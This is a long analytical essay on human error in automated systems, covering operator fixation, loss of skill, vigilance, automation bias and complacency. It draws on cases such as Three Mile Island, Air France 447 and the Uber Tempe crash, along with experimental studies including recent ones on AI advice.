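Woods and colleagues use the term fixation for cases in which an operator's first diagnosis fits the evidence available at the time, but the operator fails to revise it as new evidence arrives. Some crews repeat the same action or recheck the same instrument without making progress. Others move between many explanations without considering the right one. Still others insist that nothing is wrong and explain away each sign to the contrary. Fixation can be hard to recognize as it happens, because ignoring an odd reading is often correct. Control rooms produce false alarms,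 and an operator who pursued every one would never form a coherent picture of the plant.

A more recent simulator study shows how a correct diagnosis can become wrong while a crew is using it. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, reanalysed recordings of five crews of licensed operators. In one emergency, a small leak began in one steam generator, and eight minutes later a larger one began in another. At first, the crews correctly thought that only one generator was leaking. The larger leak then hid the effects of the smaller one, and crews could plausibly attribute the radiation readings near the smaller leak to the neighbouring generator.

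Only two of the five crews worked out that both generators were leaking. One had kept several explanations open from the start, and its members spoke of the "ruptured steam generator or generators". The other changed its mind when a field operator, who inspects equipment outside the control room, called to report radiation in both. Two of the other crews sent a field operator to take samples but never asked for the results. In the remaining crew, two members repeatedly suggested testing the other generator, but the supervisor disagreed and did not act on this. Some crews changed their minds about which generator was leaking but still thought only one was.

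Andersen and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. They set out to find signs of bias in five crews operating a simulated plant that differed from their own. The experimenters also played the field operators, so they chose to provide the information in the call that changed one crew's diagnosis. The case is still a clear example of people who had the means to discover an error but didn't make the comparison.

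During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the feedback itself was misleading. Baxter (2000), in *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, describes how the accident began with a blockage in the plant's secondary water system, which removes heat from the water around the reactor core. When the secondary flow stopped, the core water heated up and a relief valve opened to release the pressure. The valve then stuck open when it should have closed, and water kept escaping. The control panel indicator seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

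The operators therefore saw no mismatch, because they expected a closed valve and the panel appeared to show one. The water level misled them in a similar way. Steam bubbles had pushed up the level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the core water under pressure, so the reactor seemed to have too much water when it was losing water. They had learned in training that too much water was dangerous, so they shut down the pumps that were replacing what had escaped. Shutting down the pumps was a mistake rather than a slip, and it made the accident worse.

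Other instruments showed signs that the valve was open. The pipe leading from it was at 140 degrees instead of the normal 90, which the operators attributed to leftover heat. The pressure and temperature of the core water were lower than they should have been, and water was collecting in the sump of the containment building. Baxter writes that the operators ignored these signs or explained them away. The operators had to pick out the signs, which look conclusive when listed together, while about 100 alarms were sounding. Each sign could also have had a harmless cause, and the indicator and the water level both seemed to contradict them.

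By Baxter's account, the damage did not begin until two hours after the start, so a correct diagnosis during most of that time could have prevented it. A little later, a newly arrived shift supervisor suspected that the relief valve was leaking. The operators closed a backup valve in the same line, and the water stopped escaping.

The supervisor had not spent two hours believing that the valve was closed, which fits Woods's finding about fresh views. But by the time he arrived, the high temperatures had also lasted much longer, making leftover heat a less convincing explanation. A single accident can't show how much each advantage helped. It also can't show how often newcomers simply accept the crew's explanation, since accident accounts are much less likely to mention an arrival who changes nothing.

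## What happens to operators' skill and understanding when automation does the routine work?

To notice an error, an operator has to know what the right result looks like. Operators get much of that knowledge from doing the work themselves, so they may lose it when automation does the work for them. In laboratory experiments, people have generally recovered less well from a failure when automation had been doing more of the task. There is less evidence from professionals in realistic settings, and it is more mixed.

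### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. But designers can automate only what they can specify in advance. Everything else stays with the operator, who may be left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over if it stops working properly.

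Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process smoothly from one steady level to another with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how large an adjustment to make and when. A former expert who has spent years watching the controller may therefore control the process like a beginner. If the temperature starts swinging after they take over, they will also find it hard to tell whether the plant has a fault or they turned the valve too far.

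Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would lack this practice. A plant could therefore run safely for years after automation, then become more dangerous as its older staff retired.

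Some operators come in early to build up a picture of the process, which consists mostly of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. For example, an operator may know that a tank will be full in ten minutes and that another valve has to open first. Someone who has only been watching has to respond to an alarm without this picture.

These problems combine when operators have to take over from the automation. They usually take over because something is wrong with the process, so they need to do unusual things to control it. Bainbridge concludes that they need more skill and a lighter workload than average at that point, when they are likely to have less skill and more work.

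Bainbridge also doubts that operators who can no longer do the automatic system's job can still check its work, partly because people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Her more basic objection is that a computer can decide faster than a person, using more variables and more precise criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what the operator should base that judgement on.

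I think this is too strong as a general claim, because people can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. A pilot who couldn't calculate the most efficient descent can still see that the aircraft is heading for a mountain. The argument works better for less obvious mistakes, such as a descent that wastes fuel. For cases where people must check the details, Bainbridge suggests having the computer make decisions using methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

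### A sudden handover: Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how these problems can combine. On the night of 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

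The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described what followed in its 2012 final report. The aircraft was still flyable, and the airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. If the pilots had kept the nose and the thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would have stayed close to level flight. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

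In the first half minute, the aircraft rolled from side to side as the pilot tried to level the wings, much like a process swinging around its target when an inexperienced operator controls it. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude, and they had no time to understand the situation before they had to act. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it.

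The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not recognise the stall. A newly arrived supervisor at Three Mile Island had suspected the right fault, but the captain had less to go on, because the stall warning stopped within seconds of his return. The measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated it as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the speed reading became valid again and the warning restarted. Lowering the nose could easily have seemed to be causing the problem.

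The accident closely fits Bainbridge's account of takeover, but it doesn't show that automation had eroded these pilots' skills. They may never have had the skills they needed, since nobody had trained them to fly by hand at that altitude. The misleading warning might have confused even pilots with more practice. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so pilots can survive a sudden handover like this.

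### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Experiments can separate the effect of automation from the details of a single accident. In early work, Wickens and Kessel found that people were better at noticing failures in a system when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored an automatic controller. Barry Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, describes this work in a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge's paper.

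Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens after automation fails. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes decisions using rules taken from human experts, and varied how much control people kept. They also measured situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it signifies and what is likely to happen next. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from actively working on the information to passively receiving it.

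Researchers call this being "out of the loop", meaning that the operator no longer follows the process closely enough to take over well. The experiment was too short for skills to fade from disuse, so it suggests that operators can be slow to recover even with their skills intact. Yearly simulator practice might therefore preserve a pilot's skills without helping the pilot keep track of what the aircraft is doing on a given flight.

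In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if a system does more of one stage of the work, or if it also handles later stages. A hospital system might only draw attention to a patient's symptoms, or it might also make a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and give the drug through a pump. Onnasch and colleagues were testing the idea that more automation should improve performance while it works but make performance worse when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

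The meta-analysis measured how consistently each outcome rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1. With more automation, routine performance tended to improve (an average of +0.51), while workload (−0.24), situation awareness (−0.29) and performance after a return to manual control (−0.34) tended to fall. The average for the return to manual control is in the direction Bainbridge would expect, but only nine of the experiments measured it, and only five of those found that performance got worse with more automation.

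The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared a system that only interprets information with one that also chooses what to do, with a figure of −0.90 for recovery. This result is the basis for advising designers to let operators keep making some of the decisions. The advice makes sense, since someone who has to choose an action has a reason to understand the situation. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery, so the advice has less support than readers might infer from such a large figure.

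Most of the participants were students, who may respond to a failure differently from professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computer system that did varying amounts of the work. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

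Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test because a valve in the plant failed, not the computer system. A system that helps crews run procedures could well help them deal with a faulty valve. Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, for which operators judged how important various plant readings were, not what the readings currently showed. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in failures. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

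The small number of crews is a good reason not to conclude much from the missing effect on failures. But it can't easily explain why situation awareness rose, because a small study is more likely to miss an effect than to find one in the opposite direction. The complaint about the measure is more convincing here, although researchers have no well-validated measure of situation awareness for process control. The objection about the valve is also correct, but operators often face equipment faults while the automation is working normally. If automation helps them with those faults, designers should count that as a benefit, even if it makes automation failures harder to handle.

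Tao (2021), another nuclear experiment, gave a different result. It tested emergency procedures at different levels of automation and found that at a high level, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but also had lower situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't safely use laboratory results to predict how people will perform in a real plant. If so, we should also be careful about applying results from one nuclear simulator to a cockpit. The trade-off seems real in simple tasks, but nobody has yet tested it well enough in complex ones.

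Even if the trade-off holds everywhere, automation could still make a system safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators of a manual plant face 100 disturbances a year and mishandle 1% of them:

100 × 0.01 = 1 accident a year

Now suppose that automation deals with 95 of these disturbances, and that the operators, who are out of practice, mishandle 10% of the other five:

5 × 0.10 = 0.5 accidents a year

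The operators have become ten times worse at handling a disturbance, yet the plant has half as many accidents, assuming the automation causes none itself. An investigator who looked only at the accidents would see operators struggling to take over and might blame the automation.

### How much skill do people lose?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded the pilots' performance and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without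 a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

This result only partly supports Bainbridge, who expected manual skills to deteriorate too. The pilots may have learned those skills so thoroughly early in their careers that they needed little practice to keep them. Airline pilots also still fly by hand some of the time, especially around take-off and landing, whereas the map display tracks their position for the entire flight. We can't tell from these findings how well these pilots would have hand-flown an aircraft at 35,000 feet after losing their airspeed readings.

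Casner and colleagues also found that pilots who let their minds wander more while the automation was on tended to do worse at the thinking tasks. One explanation is that pilots keep these skills by following what the automation does and working out what should come next. But pilots who were already weaker at navigation might have been less inclined to follow along, so we can't tell from the correlation which came first. The researchers tested the pilots only once, so they could show which skills were weak but not how much each pilot had lost.

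Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors at four centres in Poland performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced a system that marks suspicious areas on the video. The doctors examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it afterwards.

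That is a fall of six percentage points. The medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be small or quite large. Detection fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards, too few to show whether they were missing any.

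Each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to ICT&health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills*. The study lasted only from September 2021 to March 2022, and it seems surprising that such experienced doctors could lose much skill within about three months. They may instead have changed how they looked at the screen, for example by expecting a marker to appear whenever something was there. Budzyń and colleagues describe a possible negative effect on the doctors' behaviour, which would cover either explanation. Testing the doctors again after several weeks without AI would help distinguish these explanations, since a habit of waiting for the marker might fade sooner than a lost skill would return.

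The fall may also have had a cause other than AI. The researchers had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the result. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients could have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have been busier in the later period, since the study includes 1,382 examinations from that period, with and without AI, and 795 from the earlier one.

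The detection rate in examinations with AI makes me more cautious. ICT&health gives it as 25.3%, which is higher than the doctors' later rate without AI but lower than their rate before they had AI. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, so if nothing else had changed at the centres, we would expect doctors using it to do at least as well as before. Perhaps the patients in the later period had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time. Or perhaps the doctors were searching so much less carefully that the AI only partly made up for it.

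Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, also argued that if regular use of AI makes doctors worse without it, earlier trials may have overstated its benefits. Some of the doctors in those trials were already used to working with AI, so the comparison group, working without it, would have done worse than doctors who had never used it. The same problem would affect any trial that switches the same professionals between working with automation and working without it.

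### Is human variability a fault to remove?

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that engineers have compared people with machines since the 1940s and found people unreliable. They say engineers have therefore used training, procedures, design and automation to make people's behaviour more uniform. Hollnagel and Dekker think this is a mistake, because systems mostly work thanks to people who adjust what they do when the design doesn't fit the situation.

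A study by Cook and Woods of a new patient monitor for heart surgery shows how work as people actually do it can differ from work as designers imagine it. Before each operation, anaesthesia staff had to match the sensors to channels, label and zero them, and call up a particular window on the screen, because otherwise they couldn't follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that they called the result the "normal" screen. If a hospital had insisted on the standard settings, its staff would have worked more consistently, but patients would have been less safe.

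Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, partly so that pilots who knew earlier models would need no new training. The pilots did not know the software existed, so they could not learn how to respond to it. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that trying to minimize pilots' training left them without the means to adapt when they needed to.

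This is a good objection to designs that assume operators will only follow instructions, and it fits what Morris and Rouse saw in people who took precautions before any error had occurred. But Hollnagel and Dekker support it with selected cases and don't estimate how often people's adjustments help and how often they do harm. The pilot of Air France 447 also did something a designer would not have expected by pulling the nose up, which led to the stall. Designers can also make work more uniform without losing anything useful. If every switch in a plant moves in the direction people expect, operators make fewer slips and are just as free to improvise in an emergency.

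Hollnagel and Dekker agree that variability has to stay within acceptable limits. They want designers to set those limits by finding out how people actually do the work, for example by asking operators what gets in their way, rather than by enforcing compliance. Their position is closer to Bainbridge's than their criticism of the field might suggest. She thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

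People can adjust well only if they understand what they are adjusting, so they need practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than responses to particular failures. She also thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

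## When do people miss an automatic system's failures or follow its wrong advice?

To take over from an automatic system that fails, an operator has to notice the failure. People's attention declines during a long watch, whether or not they are watching automation. They also miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they can look for as long as they like. And they may check a system less often because it has been reliable. Researchers call this complacency if people check less often than the system's reliability warrants.

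### Long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe a robust decline in performance after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

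Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory distinguishes a watcher's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell signals from other events, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a signal. Watchers could report fewer signals because their sensitivity falls, their criterion rises, or they look away. The figures below are invented, and the strength of the evidence is assumed to follow a bell curve.

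| State of the watcher | Signals reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% |
| Wants more evidence before reporting | 50% | 2% |
| Less able to tell signals from other events | 50% | 16% |
| Looks away 40% of the time | 50% | 10% |

The share of signals that people report can fall by the same amount whether they become more cautious or less sensitive, so researchers need the false alarms to tell these causes apart. Even false alarms can mislead, because, as Klein and Feltmate point out, a person who stops attending for part of the watch produces much the same data as one who has become both more cautious and less sensitive. In the 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they lost sensitivity. Researchers have recently questioned the evidence for lost sensitivity, partly because people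 in many of these studies gave very few false alarms.

The decline also affects people who watch automation. In one simulation, people monitored a partly automated car for hazards during a 40-minute drive, and they detected fewer as the drive went on.

### Rare targets

Mackworth's signals appeared briefly, so anyone whose attention lapsed for a moment could miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with breast cancer screening, where the image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. But only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, and this rarity itself makes radiologists miss some cases.

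When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across many tasks, making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. People mainly become more reluctant to say that a target is present, and in a leading account they also stop searching sooner. Feedback can strengthen the effect, because people who repeatedly learn that "nothing there" was correct come to expect no target.

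Experts miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The higher miss rate when cancer was rare is consistent with the laboratory work, although the two settings also differed in other ways, such as whether a patient's treatment depended on the reading.

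The failures of a reliable automatic system are also rare targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong and its operator misses 10% of these errors, so five go unnoticed. If engineers reduce the errors to five, but the operator now misses 40% of them, two go unnoticed. Errors have fallen by 90%, but unnoticed errors have fallen by only 60%.

### Steady automation and other work

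*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first empirical evidence that steady automation can make people worse at noticing its failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which people had to catch.

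For some people, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it detected about 88% of malfunctions) or low (about 56%). For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. They detected 33% of these on average, compared with 82% for people whose routine had alternating reliability. In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was.

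Each change in reliability may have reminded people to check, which would explain this difference. A long watch alone can't explain it, because both groups watched for the same time. The rarity of failures doesn't explain it well either, because some people in the constant condition had a routine that missed almost half of the malfunctions, so they had more failures to find than people with the alternating routine. The problem was absent when monitoring was the only task, which suggests that people were giving their attention to the jobs they had to do by hand.

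### The two forms of automation bias

Automation bias means relying on an automatic aid instead of checking for oneself. People can miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's wrong advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes a study that measured both errors in 80 students doing a simulated flying task. The students had to keep a circle on target with a joystick, press a button when they passed certain points on a map, and respond when a gauge went into the red.

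Half of the students had an aid that displayed a message when they needed to act. The eight trials included 100 events. The aid gave no message for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six.

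Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, it added about 11 correct responses. On the other 12, it cost about six. That is a gain of 0.127 for each event the aid got right and a loss of 0.516 for each one it got wrong, so we can estimate the share of wrong events, *p*, at which the aid stops helping:

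0.127 × (1 − *p*) = 0.516 × *p*, so *p* ≈ 0.20

An aid that was wrong about one event in five would therefore give no benefit. This assumes that people would rely on it just as much, which they probably wouldn't, and that all errors are equally serious. In a cockpit, the harm from following one wrong instruction to shut down an engine could outweigh many small improvements.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. But the students reported these views afterwards, so their answers may partly reflect how they had used the aid. The error counts also don't show why a student followed a wrong instruction. The student might not have looked at the gauge, might have read it but trusted the aid more, or might have looked without taking in the reading.

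### When is it sensible not to check?

A missed failure does not prove that someone checked too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance in *Complacency*. Checking takes time and attention, so it is worth doing only if:

chance of a failure × cost of missing it > cost of checking

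Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 times, a missed error costs ten minutes of rework, and a check takes five seconds. Each check saves an average of only 0.6 seconds of rework, so the sensible policy is not to check. If a missed error costs an eight-hour day, each check saves almost 29 seconds and is clearly worthwhile. (This assumes that a check always catches the error.)

Moray also argues that even someone who divides their attention perfectly between several displays will miss some failures, because they can look at only one display at a time. To identify complacency, a researcher therefore has to work out how often an ideal operator would look at each display, and then record where people actually look. The ideal frequency depends on how fast the display changes, how likely it is to show a fault and how serious a missed fault would be. People are complacent if they look less often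 than the ideal operator, even if they miss nothing. Those who look about as often are not complacent, even if they miss a failure, and those who look more often are too sceptical and may do other tasks worse as a result.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this idea to a flight simulation in which one of the tasks was automated. It assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and compared the one with the lowest penalty with data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. If they had been growing complacent, we would expect their efficiency to fall. The result depends on the penalties in the model, but it shows that a low detection rate is not enough to establish complacency.

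In the same model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This is surprising, because the formula above favours fewer checks when failures are rarer. The time available to respond may help to reconcile the two. It determines how often someone must look to catch failures, whereas reliability affects whether catching them is worth the effort. In Skitka's task, a gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds if nobody responded, so someone who looked every 30 seconds would miss most of the unflagged gauge events, however rare they were.

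Skitka's students probably relied on the aid too much, though their reliance may have been partly rational, since it gave them a better total score than working without the aid. They thought the aid flagged only about 81% of events, when it actually flagged 94%, so they believed they had more reason to check than they actually had. They also did no better at tracking than students without the aid, although we might expect them to if checking less had saved attention. Someone who followed the aid when it was right, but used the gauges and map as well as the unaided students did when it was wrong, would have scored about 95. Checking took attention, so this score may overstate what was possible.

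### Advice from AI systems

The effort of checking also affects how people respond to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on advanced AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took more effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Because the researchers varied the effort, the experiment supports the view that effort causes some of the reliance. It does not show whether people corrected too little for what was at stake. The researchers did not randomly assign attitudes to AI, so people with favourable views may have differed in other ways.

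*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants saw ten aircraft for up to ten seconds each and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy's. In most trials they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

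In the easier trials with AI advice, people had enough visual information to check the advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. These trials include ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and people's background in AI and views of it.

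The difference might come from the cadets' training, but the study can't establish this. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer, so accepting advice may be sensible. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five practice trials measure ability only roughly. Also, the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people first used AI chatbots in between.

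Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of trials. However, this analysis seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change, because its number of trials is close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether people distrusted AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the system or analyst had been extensively tested. This was sensible given what they were told, although in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

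In the third study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. With the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the right side in agreement with it. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but when experts switched sides in agreement with it, they were wrong slightly more often than right. Time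 pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it left the resulting estimates off by an average of 28 points instead of 19.

No group repeated the task without AI, so we don't know how many of the 38 assessments would have crossed to the wrong side of the threshold anyway. An expert who says 27% one day might easily say 23% two weeks later. The study also measured automation bias only near one threshold. Neither it nor the West Point study tested whether people miss problems that an AI system fails to flag.

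Skitka's students and the cadets both followed wrong instructions in 3.9% of all events, but the students followed 65% of the wrong instructions they received, and the cadets only about 8%. The students' aid was seldom wrong, whereas about half of the recommendations the cadets received were wrong. The students also had several tasks to do at once and didn't have to give their own answer before seeing the advice. Because the studies differed in these ways, the low rates in the recent ones don't show that people have become better at resisting wrong advice, or that AI advice is easier to resist.

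### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path.

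The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while Uber's system was in control. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, so the operator had to notice the danger without help from the car.

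The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had recently gone from two operators in each car to one, and its managers seldom checked the recordings of the operators.

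Declining attention doesn't explain the crash well, because the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes and the operator had looked down repeatedly throughout the trip. The rarity of the hazard may have contributed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when they are rare, and a person crossing a dark road away from a crossing is unusual. But rarity can explain only why someone who is watching the road misses a hazard, and the operator was not watching it.

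Moray's test gives a clearer answer here than in most of the experiments, because the investigators had video of where the operator looked. At about 40 miles an hour, a car travels almost 300 feet in five seconds. A person who looks away for that long can fail to see a hazard until it is too late to brake, however rarely the system fails. Missing the hazard could kill someone, while watching the road meant missing a television programme. So the operator was complacent in Moray's sense, although many uneventful trips could have made looking away seem safe. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

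## Can machines catch operators' errors, and when do warnings help?

People are poor at watching automatic systems that seldom fail, so designers have also made machines watch people. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, traces this idea to his 1980 paper with Renwick Curry. A computer can check every action without getting tired, but it can catch an error only if it has something to compare the action with, and a warning helps only if the operator acts on it.

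### What each kind of check needs to know

A limiting function is the simplest protection, but its designer has to know in advance which actions are never acceptable. On the Airbus A320, introduced in 1988, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computer will stop raising the nose before the wings stall. The limit covers both slips, where the pilot pulls too hard by accident, and mistakes, where the pilot does so because of a wrong belief.

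Limits work much less well when the right action depends on the circumstances. The flight computers Wiener studied rejected entries in the wrong format, which sometimes annoyed pilots. He watched one crew make five errors trying to enter a single point on their route before the captain found a correctly formatted entry on another page and copied it. But the computers generally accepted any correctly formatted entry. A captain flying from Atlanta to Miami typed TEEPE, a point in Texas, instead of TEPEE, a point near Tampa, and the computer added it to the route. A limit also wouldn't help the pilot who enters 3,000 feet instead of 8,000, because aircraft often fly at 3,000 feet.

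A limiting function can prevent a lapse only if a later step depends on the forgotten one. For example, a cash machine that holds back the money until the customer has taken their card makes it hard to leave the card behind.

Another approach is to check the effects of the operator's actions. Bainbridge prefers this to checking the sequence of actions, unless the task requires a fixed sequence, because a check on effects "does not make assumptions about the strategy used". For instance, pilots can descend to the same altitude using different autopilot modes. A program that checked the altitude rather than one particular sequence of actions would not flag a pilot for choosing a different mode.

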